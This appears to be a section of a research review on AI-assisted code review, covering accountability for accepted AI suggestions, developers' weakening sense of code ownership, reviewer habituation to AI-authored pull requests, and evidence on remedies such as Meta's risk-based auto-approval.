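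The sample came from the researchers' own contacts and LinkedIn groups, and 63% of those who named a country worked in Germany. Respondents agreed almost unanimously, so a different sample probably wouldn't reverse the result. But the survey didn't ask anyone to accept blame for a particular failure, which is harder than agreeing with a general rule.

### A fault caused by an accepted suggestion

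Suppose a function in an online shop's code timestamps each order with `datetime.now()`, which returns a time without a time zone. An AI reviewer suggests `datetime.now(timezone.utc)`, and the pull request's author applies the change with one click. A colleague approves the pull request, and the team lead merges it.

Another program in the shop runs every ten minutes and cancels orders that have gone unpaid for an hour. It calculates an order's age by subtracting the recorded time from `datetime.now()`. Python raises an error when a program subtracts a time with a time zone from a time without one, so the cancelling program now crashes at the first new order. Unpaid orders build up, and the shop lists items as sold out while they are still on the shelf. The suggestion was sound general advice, and the function's tests still pass.

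GitHub's records show who committed the change, who approved it and who merged it. According to GitHub, the author is responsible for committing the change and the team lead is accountable for merging it. The company that develops the software answers to its customers, and under typical terms the company that sells the AI reviewer owes those customers nothing.

The records don't show how accountable each person feels. The author may feel at fault for not checking where else the shop uses the time, or may feel that anyone would have followed such standard advice. The colleague may feel responsible for approving the change, or may have assumed that the author and the tool had already checked it.

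An author's ability to explain the code depends on how much they checked before applying the suggestion. An author who searched for other uses of the recorded time would probably have found the problem, or could at least locate it quickly. An author who only clicked to accept the suggestion would have to learn how the two programs fit together while the shop was losing sales. The engineer who wrote the cancelling program might be able to explain the problem best, despite having had no part in the change.

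Camargo's research note *It Is Not My Code Anymore* (2026) separates questions that people tend to merge: who produced the faulty code, who should have caught it, and who must get the service working again. In its hypothetical example, a developer approves model-written code without paying close attention, and a division by zero stops a student from enrolling. The developer's approval doesn't change the fact that the model produced the expression, but the developer may still have had a duty to notice the error.

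Camargo holds that assigning responsibility requires a relevant contribution, a duty that applied to the person, and evidence connecting the two. In the shop, the author contributed by applying the line, and the commit is the evidence. Whether the author had a duty to check other programs depends on what the team expects. If the team has never told authors to check them, blaming this author alone would do little good, because the next one will probably make the same mistake.

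Camargo also mentions the "moral crumple zone", researcher M. C. Elish's term for the risk that blame falls on a nearby person who had little control over a failure. This could happen to an author who must deal with dozens of AI comments before every merge and has no time to check them. The author would be easy to blame for clicking the button, but the team's rules would have helped cause the fault.

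### Ownership of code that an AI helped to write

Most research on AI and code ownership concerns code that an AI wrote at a developer's request. In *Whose Code Is It?*, Seo, Deldari and Mentis (2026) had each developer work with coding assistants at three levels of autonomy: minimal help, substantial suggestions and complete code generation. Camargo puts the number of participants at 30.

| Measure | As the assistant did more |
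|---|---|
| Feeling that the code is "mine" | Fell at each step |
| Identifying with the code | Similar for minimal help and substantial suggestions, much lower for complete code |
| Feeling responsible for the code | Lower for substantial suggestions and complete code than for minimal help, but never absent |
| Comfort in claiming ownership to technical reviewers | Fell |
| Willingness to describe how they made the code | Stayed about the same |
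| Willingness to accept accountability for production systems | Stayed about the same |

Participants felt less responsible but were just as willing to accept accountability for software that people rely on. This suggests that many developers see accountability as part of the job, even for code that doesn't feel like theirs. However, they risked little by saying so in an experiment, and their willingness doesn't show that they could repair the code.

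An author who applies one AI suggestion to a function they wrote is probably closest to the minimal-help condition, where the sense of ownership was strongest. An author who accepts dozens of suggestions, or passes every comment to an AI agent, moves towards the other conditions. Accepting a single comment may therefore have little effect on an author's sense of ownership, even if accepting them habitually weakens it.

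Students show a similar drop. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), those who had used ChatGPT considered an average of 44.6% of their submitted code to be their own, compared with 80.8% for those who had worked without AI. Two of 29 students in the ChatGPT group claimed sole authorship, while half of the other group did. Professionals may feel differently about code they are paid to maintain, so the direction of this result is more useful than its size.

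In *Beyond the Commit*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 11 developers and managers at the bank BNY Mellon about using Copilot as a coding assistant. Several valued the sense of authorship and accountability that comes from writing code themselves. They also thought that people who know the code well can fix production faults faster. One developer said, "if you wrote the majority of it, you'd know exactly where the issue is". A manager worried that newcomers would accept working code without learning the technology behind it.

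Chen and colleagues report what these people believed and did not time any repairs. The belief is reasonable, but a review comment may add to an author's understanding of the program if they ask why the suggestion is better, or slightly reduce it if they apply the suggestion unread.

Reviewers also want to know that somebody understands AI-written code. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, asking matching questions about human-authored and AI-authored pull requests. More than three quarters had reviewed at least ten AI-authored pull requests. In one question, respondents chose the two items that, if supplied in advance, would most help them review efficiently.

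| Response | Human-authored | AI-authored |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted the statement "I can explain and maintain this change" | 16.3% | 33.9% |
| Wanted a summary of which parts were AI-generated and which were edited by hand | 11.7% | 35.6% |
| Wanted a named maintenance owner | 13.8% | 12.6% |
| Would stop reviewing if ownership was unclear | 14.6% | 29.3% |

The last row comes from a separate question about the situations that most often make reviewers stop and ask for more information.

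Demand for an explicit statement doubled, while demand for a named owner hardly changed. Rahman and colleagues take this to mean that reviewers want someone to accept responsibility for the particular change, and that a name on the pull request isn't enough. Respondents were also less likely to ask for an explanation of complicated logic when the code was AI-authored. About 71% would ask a human author, but only 50% would ask the person who had prompted the AI, perhaps because they doubt that this person knows the answer.

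The same problem can arise on a smaller scale when an author applies an AI review comment. A colleague who asks why a line changed may learn only that the bot suggested it. A team could ask authors to confirm that they can explain and maintain each AI suggestion they apply. But authors could tick a box without much thought, and the survey doesn't show whether their confirmations would be true.

There is little direct evidence on how accountable developers feel for changes they make after accepting a review comment. Focus group participants discussed how they would feel, and the ownership studies concern code generated on request. An author who accepts a review comment has usually written, or at least submitted, the surrounding code, and may understand a small fix better than a newly generated program. But the comment arrives when the author thinks the work is nearly finished, which is a poor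 time to start investigating other parts of the system. A useful experiment would give authors identical comments from a colleague or a model, then ask them weeks later to explain and repair the lines they had changed.

The clearest behavioural evidence comes from Meta's first trial of AI-written fixes. Reviewers felt they had to check the fixes, even though the code's author decided whether to apply them.

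## Effects on scrutiny and code quality in teams

Meta's trial of AI-written fixes lasted only five weeks, and people may check less once a tool becomes routine. A team that reviews less closely may let more faults through and learn less about its own code. The research on these longer-term effects is mostly about people who review AI-authored pull requests. Judging AI review comments on human code is a different task, but both require deciding how closely to check a model's output.

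### Reviewers approve more as they gain experience

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten AI-authored pull requests on GitHub. These reviewers wrote 11,429 reviews over about seven months in 2025. The study has no data on AI review comments.

Yu and colleagues compared each reviewer's earlier and later reviews, because comparing experienced reviewers with newcomers would confuse the effect of experience with other differences between the two groups. They split each person's reviews halfway through the period. The share of reviews that approved the change rose from 30.1% in the first half to 36.8% in the second. Approval rates rose for 52% of reviewers, fell for 28%, and did not change for the rest.

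The researchers also sorted the reviews into ten groups by how many the reviewer had already done.

| Measure | Earliest reviews | Latest reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Inline comments per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |
| Median wait for the review (first and second halves) | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours |

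The rise of 14.5 percentage points in the first row is less reliable than the 6.7 points from the comparison of halves. Yu and colleagues say they pooled all the reviews and ordered them by their place in each reviewer's sequence. If so, the last group contains only reviews by people who reviewed a lot, and they may have been more approving from the start. The median reviewer wrote 17 reviews.

The wait runs from the opening of the pull request to its review and includes time in the queue, so reviewers did not necessarily spend longer reading the code.

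### Habituation and its rivals

Yu and colleagues think their results best fit habituation, in which people who have seen a run of acceptable changes stop looking closely and approve by reflex. Comments fell by 22%, and they fell most among the reviewers whose approval rates rose most. The researchers argue that reviewers with well-founded trust would have approved more often but inspected the code as carefully as before.

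However, the number of comments is a poor measure of care because it also depends on how many problems the code has. If the agents' code improved, equally careful reviewers would comment less and approve more, producing the same two trends.

The agents' code may well have improved, since their makers updated all four of the main agents during 2025. Yu and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence against this explanation. Pull requests did not get smaller, although changes of the same size can be easier or harder to review. In separate models for each of 343 reviewers, approval rose with the number of reviews the person had done for 65% of reviewers, but with the calendar date for only 46%. A person's review count and the date always rise together, so their effects are hard to separate.

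Experience could also improve the code reviewers see. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that for 40.1% of AI-authored pull requests on GitHub, the only person who examined the change was the developer who requested it from the agent. These developers may learn which tasks suit an agent and how to describe them. Their approval rates would then rise with practice even if they read every line.

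Learned trust is harder to separate from habituation, because both lead people to check less. Someone who has found thirty changes to be sound has some reason to spend less time on the next one. Whether they are checking too little depends on how many faults remain, and the study did not measure code quality.

Workload probably explains much of the longer wait, but it explains the approvals less well, because tired reviewers would be expected to approve everyone's code more readily. In the same projects, approval of human-authored pull requests fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, while approval of AI-authored ones rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July. These figures cover whole groups of reviewers because only 26 people had enough data to be compared with themselves.

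There is good evidence that these reviewers approved more and commented less, but it doesn't show that they missed more faults. Researchers could test this by mixing changes with known faults into the queue at different times and counting how many each reviewer caught.

### Whether a person reviews the change at all

Agarwal and colleagues report that the share of merged AI-authored pull requests on GitHub that no person had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, the same share as for human-authored ones. They describe this trend as the opposite of habituation.

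Both results can be true. Agarwal and colleagues measured whether anyone reviewed a change, while Yu and colleagues looked at what reviewers did. The periods they studied also barely overlap. People may have begun to review more of the agents' changes while giving each one less attention.

Counts of reviews also depend on what researchers accept as a review. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found no review on 61% of 33,596 AI-authored pull requests, though many of the projects may review very little. In projects with both AI-authored and human-authored pull requests, 71% of the AI-authored ones and 65% of the human-authored ones received a review. By the paper's counts, a person took part in reviewing about 30% of the AI-authored pull requests in these projects and 31% of the human-authored ones.

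The content of human comments differed more. On AI-authored pull requests in these projects, 26% of human comments were instructions to an AI agent, such as a request to fix a failing test, compared with under 2% on human-authored ones. The researchers put all other comments, except commands to other automated systems, into a single category that includes both detailed criticism and a simple "thanks". A project can therefore have many human comments even if people do little to examine the code.

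### Pull requests that only AI tools comment on

In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026) compared what happened to 2,456 AI-authored pull requests depending on who reviewed them. All had received comments but no formal approval or request for changes. The table combines the study's three categories of mixed reviewers.

| Who commented | Pull requests | Merged | Closed without a merge | Still open |
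|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only automated reviewers | 281 | 45.2% | 34.9% | 19.9% |
| Both | 999 | 63.3% | 18.6% | 18.1% |
| Only people | 1,176 | 68.4% | 21.6% | 10.0% |

The 23-point gap between the first and last rows is too large to be due to chance. The researchers conclude that human involvement substantially improves the outcome, but the causation may be reversed. People tend to comment on changes they want, and a pull request with only automated comments may be one nobody in the project cared about.

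Merge rates don't measure quality. If an AI reviewer finds a fatal flaw and the author abandons the pull request, it counts as a failure even though the review worked. It would have counted as a success if the reviewer had missed the flaw and someone had merged the change.

To explain the abandoned pull requests, Chowdhury and colleagues measured how much of the automated feedback mattered. They searched the comments on the 98 closed pull requests in the first row for words about serious problems, such as crashes and security holes, or important ones, such as slow or badly structured code. They checked the matches by hand and calculated:

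signal ratio = (comments on serious problems + comments on important problems) / all comments

A pull request with four comments, one of them about a security hole, has a ratio of 0.25. The ratio was 0.3 or lower in 60.2% of the closed pull requests, and 12 of the 13 tools averaged below 0.6.

Chowdhury and colleagues take this to confirm that noisy comments contribute to abandonment. But they did not calculate the ratio for the 127 merged pull requests that only automated tools had reviewed. If those had just as many trivial comments, which is possible, noise would not explain abandonment. The keywords may also miss real problems. A comment that a function "returns the wrong total in leap years" describes a bug without using an obvious alarm word.

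The sample also includes more than language models. GitHub's security scanner, which largely reports the findings of conventional analysis, accounted for 36 of the 98 closed pull requests, the most of any tool.

### Reverts at a company that doubled its output

What happens after the merge is a better sign of quality. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

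The company nearly reached its target after ten months. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. Within months of the announcement, automated reviewers covered more pull requests than people did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without commenting.

Despite this, the rates of reverts (changes undone after merging) and later fixes stayed flat. This is the closest thing to evidence about outcomes for a team that moved much of its reviewing to AI, and it is mildly reassuring. If the rates are per pull request, however, twice as many merges still means about twice as many reverts.

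The result can't be credited to AI review comments, because several things changed together. The AI reviewers may have caught what people no longer looked for. The coding models may have written better code, or the human comments that disappeared may never have prevented many reverts. Some harm would also take longer to appear. For example, developers would rarely revert a change because of the slight rise in complexity that Zhong and colleagues found after they adopted AI suggestions.

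### What practitioners think is happening

Code quality after a few months doesn't show whether a team still understands its code. Many developers have written about this, and Agarwal and colleagues used their writing to develop a theory of how AI changes code review.

The researchers gathered 38,709 public documents, of which 31,079 were Reddit threads and the rest were blog posts and other articles. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to filter out those that were not really about code review. They then drew a random sample of 3,100 from about 9,100 relevant documents written in 2025 and 2026.

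The same model then labelled the claims in each document and attached a quotation to every label. It did this with three sets of instructions: one neutral, one telling it to look for ways AI might harm review, and one telling it to look for ways AI might help. This produced 4,838 kinds of claim, which the researchers merged and sorted by hand over many rounds, using the model to find passages for and against each idea. They ended up with 26 concepts, such as "review depth", and 67 links between them.

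The theory proposes that fully automated review lets a team handle more changes with less waiting. The effect on quality is one of only three links that the researchers mark as contested. Some practitioners report that AI reviewers catch security holes that span several files. Others say the tools find style issues but miss faults that appear only under heavy load.

The theory's most pessimistic predictions concern understanding of the code. It proposes that a careful review teaches the reviewer how the code works, spreads that knowledge through the team, and makes people feel that the code is theirs. As one practitioner put it, "When no human has deeply reviewed the logic, nobody owns it." A shallow review does less of all this and leaves the reviewer less able to judge the next change, which makes another shallow review more likely.

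The online shop's order-time function illustrates the loop. A reviewer who traces where the shop uses the recorded time learns that another program cancels unpaid orders. A reviewer who relies on the AI reviewer's verdict may still not know about that program next month, and may approve a change to the function just as quickly.

The theory distinguishes this kind of reliance from using AI as an aid, which it predicts will make reviewers more capable. But even with this use, it predicts that reviewers who concentrate on the overall design because a tool checks the details may lose their understanding of how those details work, even if they are attentive.

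These ideas are plausible, but practitioners' opinions can't establish them. A developer who blames shallow reviews for a loss of ownership has usually seen both in one team, where tight deadlines or staff turnover could have caused both. People who post online are often early adopters, tool sellers, or developers who have just had a bad experience. A language model may have written some of the posts. The number of people who repeat a claim doesn't measure how strong the effect is.

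Agarwal and colleagues accept these limits and call their theory a proposal for others to test. Another weakness is that one model produced all three readings of each document. To test the loop directly, researchers could have some reviewers work from AI reviews and others without them for several months, then ask both groups to find faults in the same code unaided.

### Mentoring, learning and thoroughness

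Surveys give a better idea of how common these experiences are, at least within one company. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, developers compared current code review with code review before AI-assisted coding.

| Statement about review since AI-assisted coding | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| My exchanges with authors feel less like mentoring | 62% | 19% |
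| Review is less valuable for learning new approaches to coding | 50% | 28% |
| Review is less valuable for keeping up my understanding of the code | 43% | 38% |
| My reviewing has shifted towards matters such as design and intent | 71% | 14% |

The loss of mentoring is the clearest of the three. One interviewee who used to teach engineers through review now felt like "just a pass through back to these LLMs", because authors handed the comments to their agents. The difference in the third row was not statistically significant, so the survey gives little evidence that reviewers have already stopped learning about their own systems. The questions were about changes since developers began to write code with AI, so none of the answers isolates the effect of AI review comments.

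Developers also described weaker oversight. When asked how often their reviews were less thorough than they wanted, 47% said more often than before and 19% said less often. Yet 78% of those asked about their own use of AI for reviewing said it had improved the quality of their reviews. Both can be true if AI helps with each review but developers receive more changes than they can read properly. Developers who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who didn't, perhaps because overloaded reviewers are more likely to use it.

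In a survey of 100 developers at five companies by Dorner and colleagues, 47% expected to spend more time on code review in five years, 30% expected no change and 23% expected to spend less. Almost all expected language models to take part in reviews. The researchers warn that this could erode human understanding, accountability and trust, though they present the warning as their own interpretation rather than a survey finding.

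Some scrutiny may have moved to an earlier stage. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (Vella and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed software engineers in October 2024 and again in April 2025, and 95 answered both times. The engineers rated whether AI assistants made them spend more or less time on six tasks. Over the six months, their ratings shifted modestly from designing, writing and restructuring code towards reviewing, testing and debugging it. The rating for reviewing alone did not rise significantly.

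Vella and Blincoe propose the term "supervisory engineering work" for directing an AI, judging its output and correcting its mistakes. Much of this happens before a pull request exists, so records of review comments don't capture it. A drop in comments like the one Yu and colleagues found could therefore be harmless if developers had already checked their code, but their colleagues can't easily tell whether they did. One engineer trusted developers who used AI heavily "much less to know what exactly their code is doing".

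These answers come from volunteers who already used AI assistants, and with no comparison group the study can't say what caused the shift.

### Remedies and how far researchers have tested them

Researchers and companies have suggested several ways to protect human scrutiny. Only the first in the table has results on faults that appeared after the code was merged.

| Remedy | Evidence so far | Tested against later faults? |
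|---|---|---|
| Sending only riskier changes to people | Large deployment at Meta | Partly, without a fair comparison |
| Attaching evidence and intent to a change | Developers' opinions | No |
| Showing fewer AI comments | Records of which comments led to edits | No |
| Reviewing the code before seeing the AI's review | No direct test | No |

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that can approve and merge some changes without a human reviewer. RADAR first checks who or what wrote the change and excludes sensitive code. A statistical model then estimates how likely the change is to cause a failure in a live service. By default, only the safest 5% of human-written changes qualify, compared with the safest 50% from some trusted automated sources. Next, a language model reads the code and must report a confidence of at least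 8 out of 10 and no sign of risk before automated tests run.

RADAR reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000. Developers reverted these changes a third as often as others, and the changes caused incidents one fiftieth as often.

Most of that difference could come from the choice of changes. Adams and colleagues give an example in which the risk model is set to flag 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The other 40% of incident-causing changes would be among the 90% that were not flagged, so a flagged change would be 13.5 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one, regardless of who reviewed it. RADAR takes many of its changes from an even safer group, including routine edits by programs with a clean record. A fair test would send a random share of the qualifying changes to human reviewers and compare the results.

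The figures show that Meta could stop reviewing many changes by hand without a large increase in incidents. They don't show whether reviewers then gave riskier changes more attention, the benefit that matters for scrutiny. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026), which proposes a similar system but doesn't test it, warns that a dangerous change with a low risk score could escape rigorous review. It suggests a second check on the routing decisions.

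Risk scores could also guide a reviewer within a single change. For *Trust-Calibrated Code Review*, developers helped design a tool that marks the risk of each file and line. After watching an animated demonstration, 63% of 43 practitioners expected the tool to reduce their effort, but nobody used it to look for faults. The marks might direct reviewers to the right lines, or they might cause the same anchoring as a list of AI comments.

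In *Level Up!*, 36% of developers had told reviewers more about the author's intent and decisions or seen this done, and 26% named it among the two most helpful remedies. 27% said the same of expecting authors to review their own changes before submitting them. Rahman and colleagues similarly found demand for authors to state that they can explain and maintain their code.

These requests are sensible because a reviewer can't judge whether code does the right thing without knowing its purpose. But no study has measured whether reviewers who get this information find more faults. An author can also have a model write the explanation, and a fluent explanation of an unchecked change might make a reviewer less careful.

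Filters like Atlassian's remove some comments that developers would ignore, but they may also remove a warning about a real bug. Chowdhury and colleagues recommend tools with a narrow purpose, such as security checks, because they expect these to raise fewer false alarms. Their example, a specialised tool, had a perfect signal ratio but had reviewed only one of the 98 pull requests.

Filtering out trivial comments is still reasonable, because each one takes time that a reviewer could spend on the code. A team that tries this should sometimes check what the filter discards.

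Tufano and colleagues recommend showing the AI's review after the human review. Of the four remedies, this one deals most directly with anchoring. It would also preserve the practice reviewers need to keep their skills. No experiment has yet compared this order with showing the AI's review first.

*Level Up!* seems to recommend the reverse, that authors work through an AI review before any colleague looks at the change. The two proposals could be combined if the author dealt with the AI's comments privately, the reviewer then read the improved code without a list of AI comments, and the tool showed any remaining concerns at the end. Teams would lose some of the learning that comes from discussing small mistakes, but colleagues wouldn't have to sort through the tool's weaker comments.

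Yu and colleagues suggest three further measures for teams that review AI-authored code: rotating reviewers, checking long runs of approvals by one person, and showing reviewers how their approval rate has changed, along with data on later defects. They did not test any of these measures. Reviewers would need the defect data because a rising approval rate can be justified.

### The missing link to later defects

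No published study appears to follow AI review comments through to later defects or incidents. Adams and colleagues tracked changes that a system had approved, and He and colleagues tracked reverts across a whole company, but neither compared similar changes with and without AI comments. Yang and colleagues showed that an AI reviewer can identify bugs that people had missed, but they did not show whether developers would have acted on the warnings.

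Researchers could study how AI comments relate to the later quality of software. Agarwal and colleagues note that, before AI reviewers existed, researchers linked participation in code review to later software quality. A study of AI comments would need to record each comment, how the code's author responded, and whether that part of the program later failed. Because teams already choose where to use AI reviewers, a company would ideally decide at random which pull requests receive AI comments.

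If developers normally revert 1% of merged changes and AI comments cut this to 0.8%, a trial would need about 35,000 pull requests in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if results vary widely between teams. The company that He and colleagues studied produced about 7,000 pull requests a month on average, so it could have gathered the 70,000 needed for two groups in ten months. Serious incidents are usually much rarer than reverts, so only the largest companies could study them.
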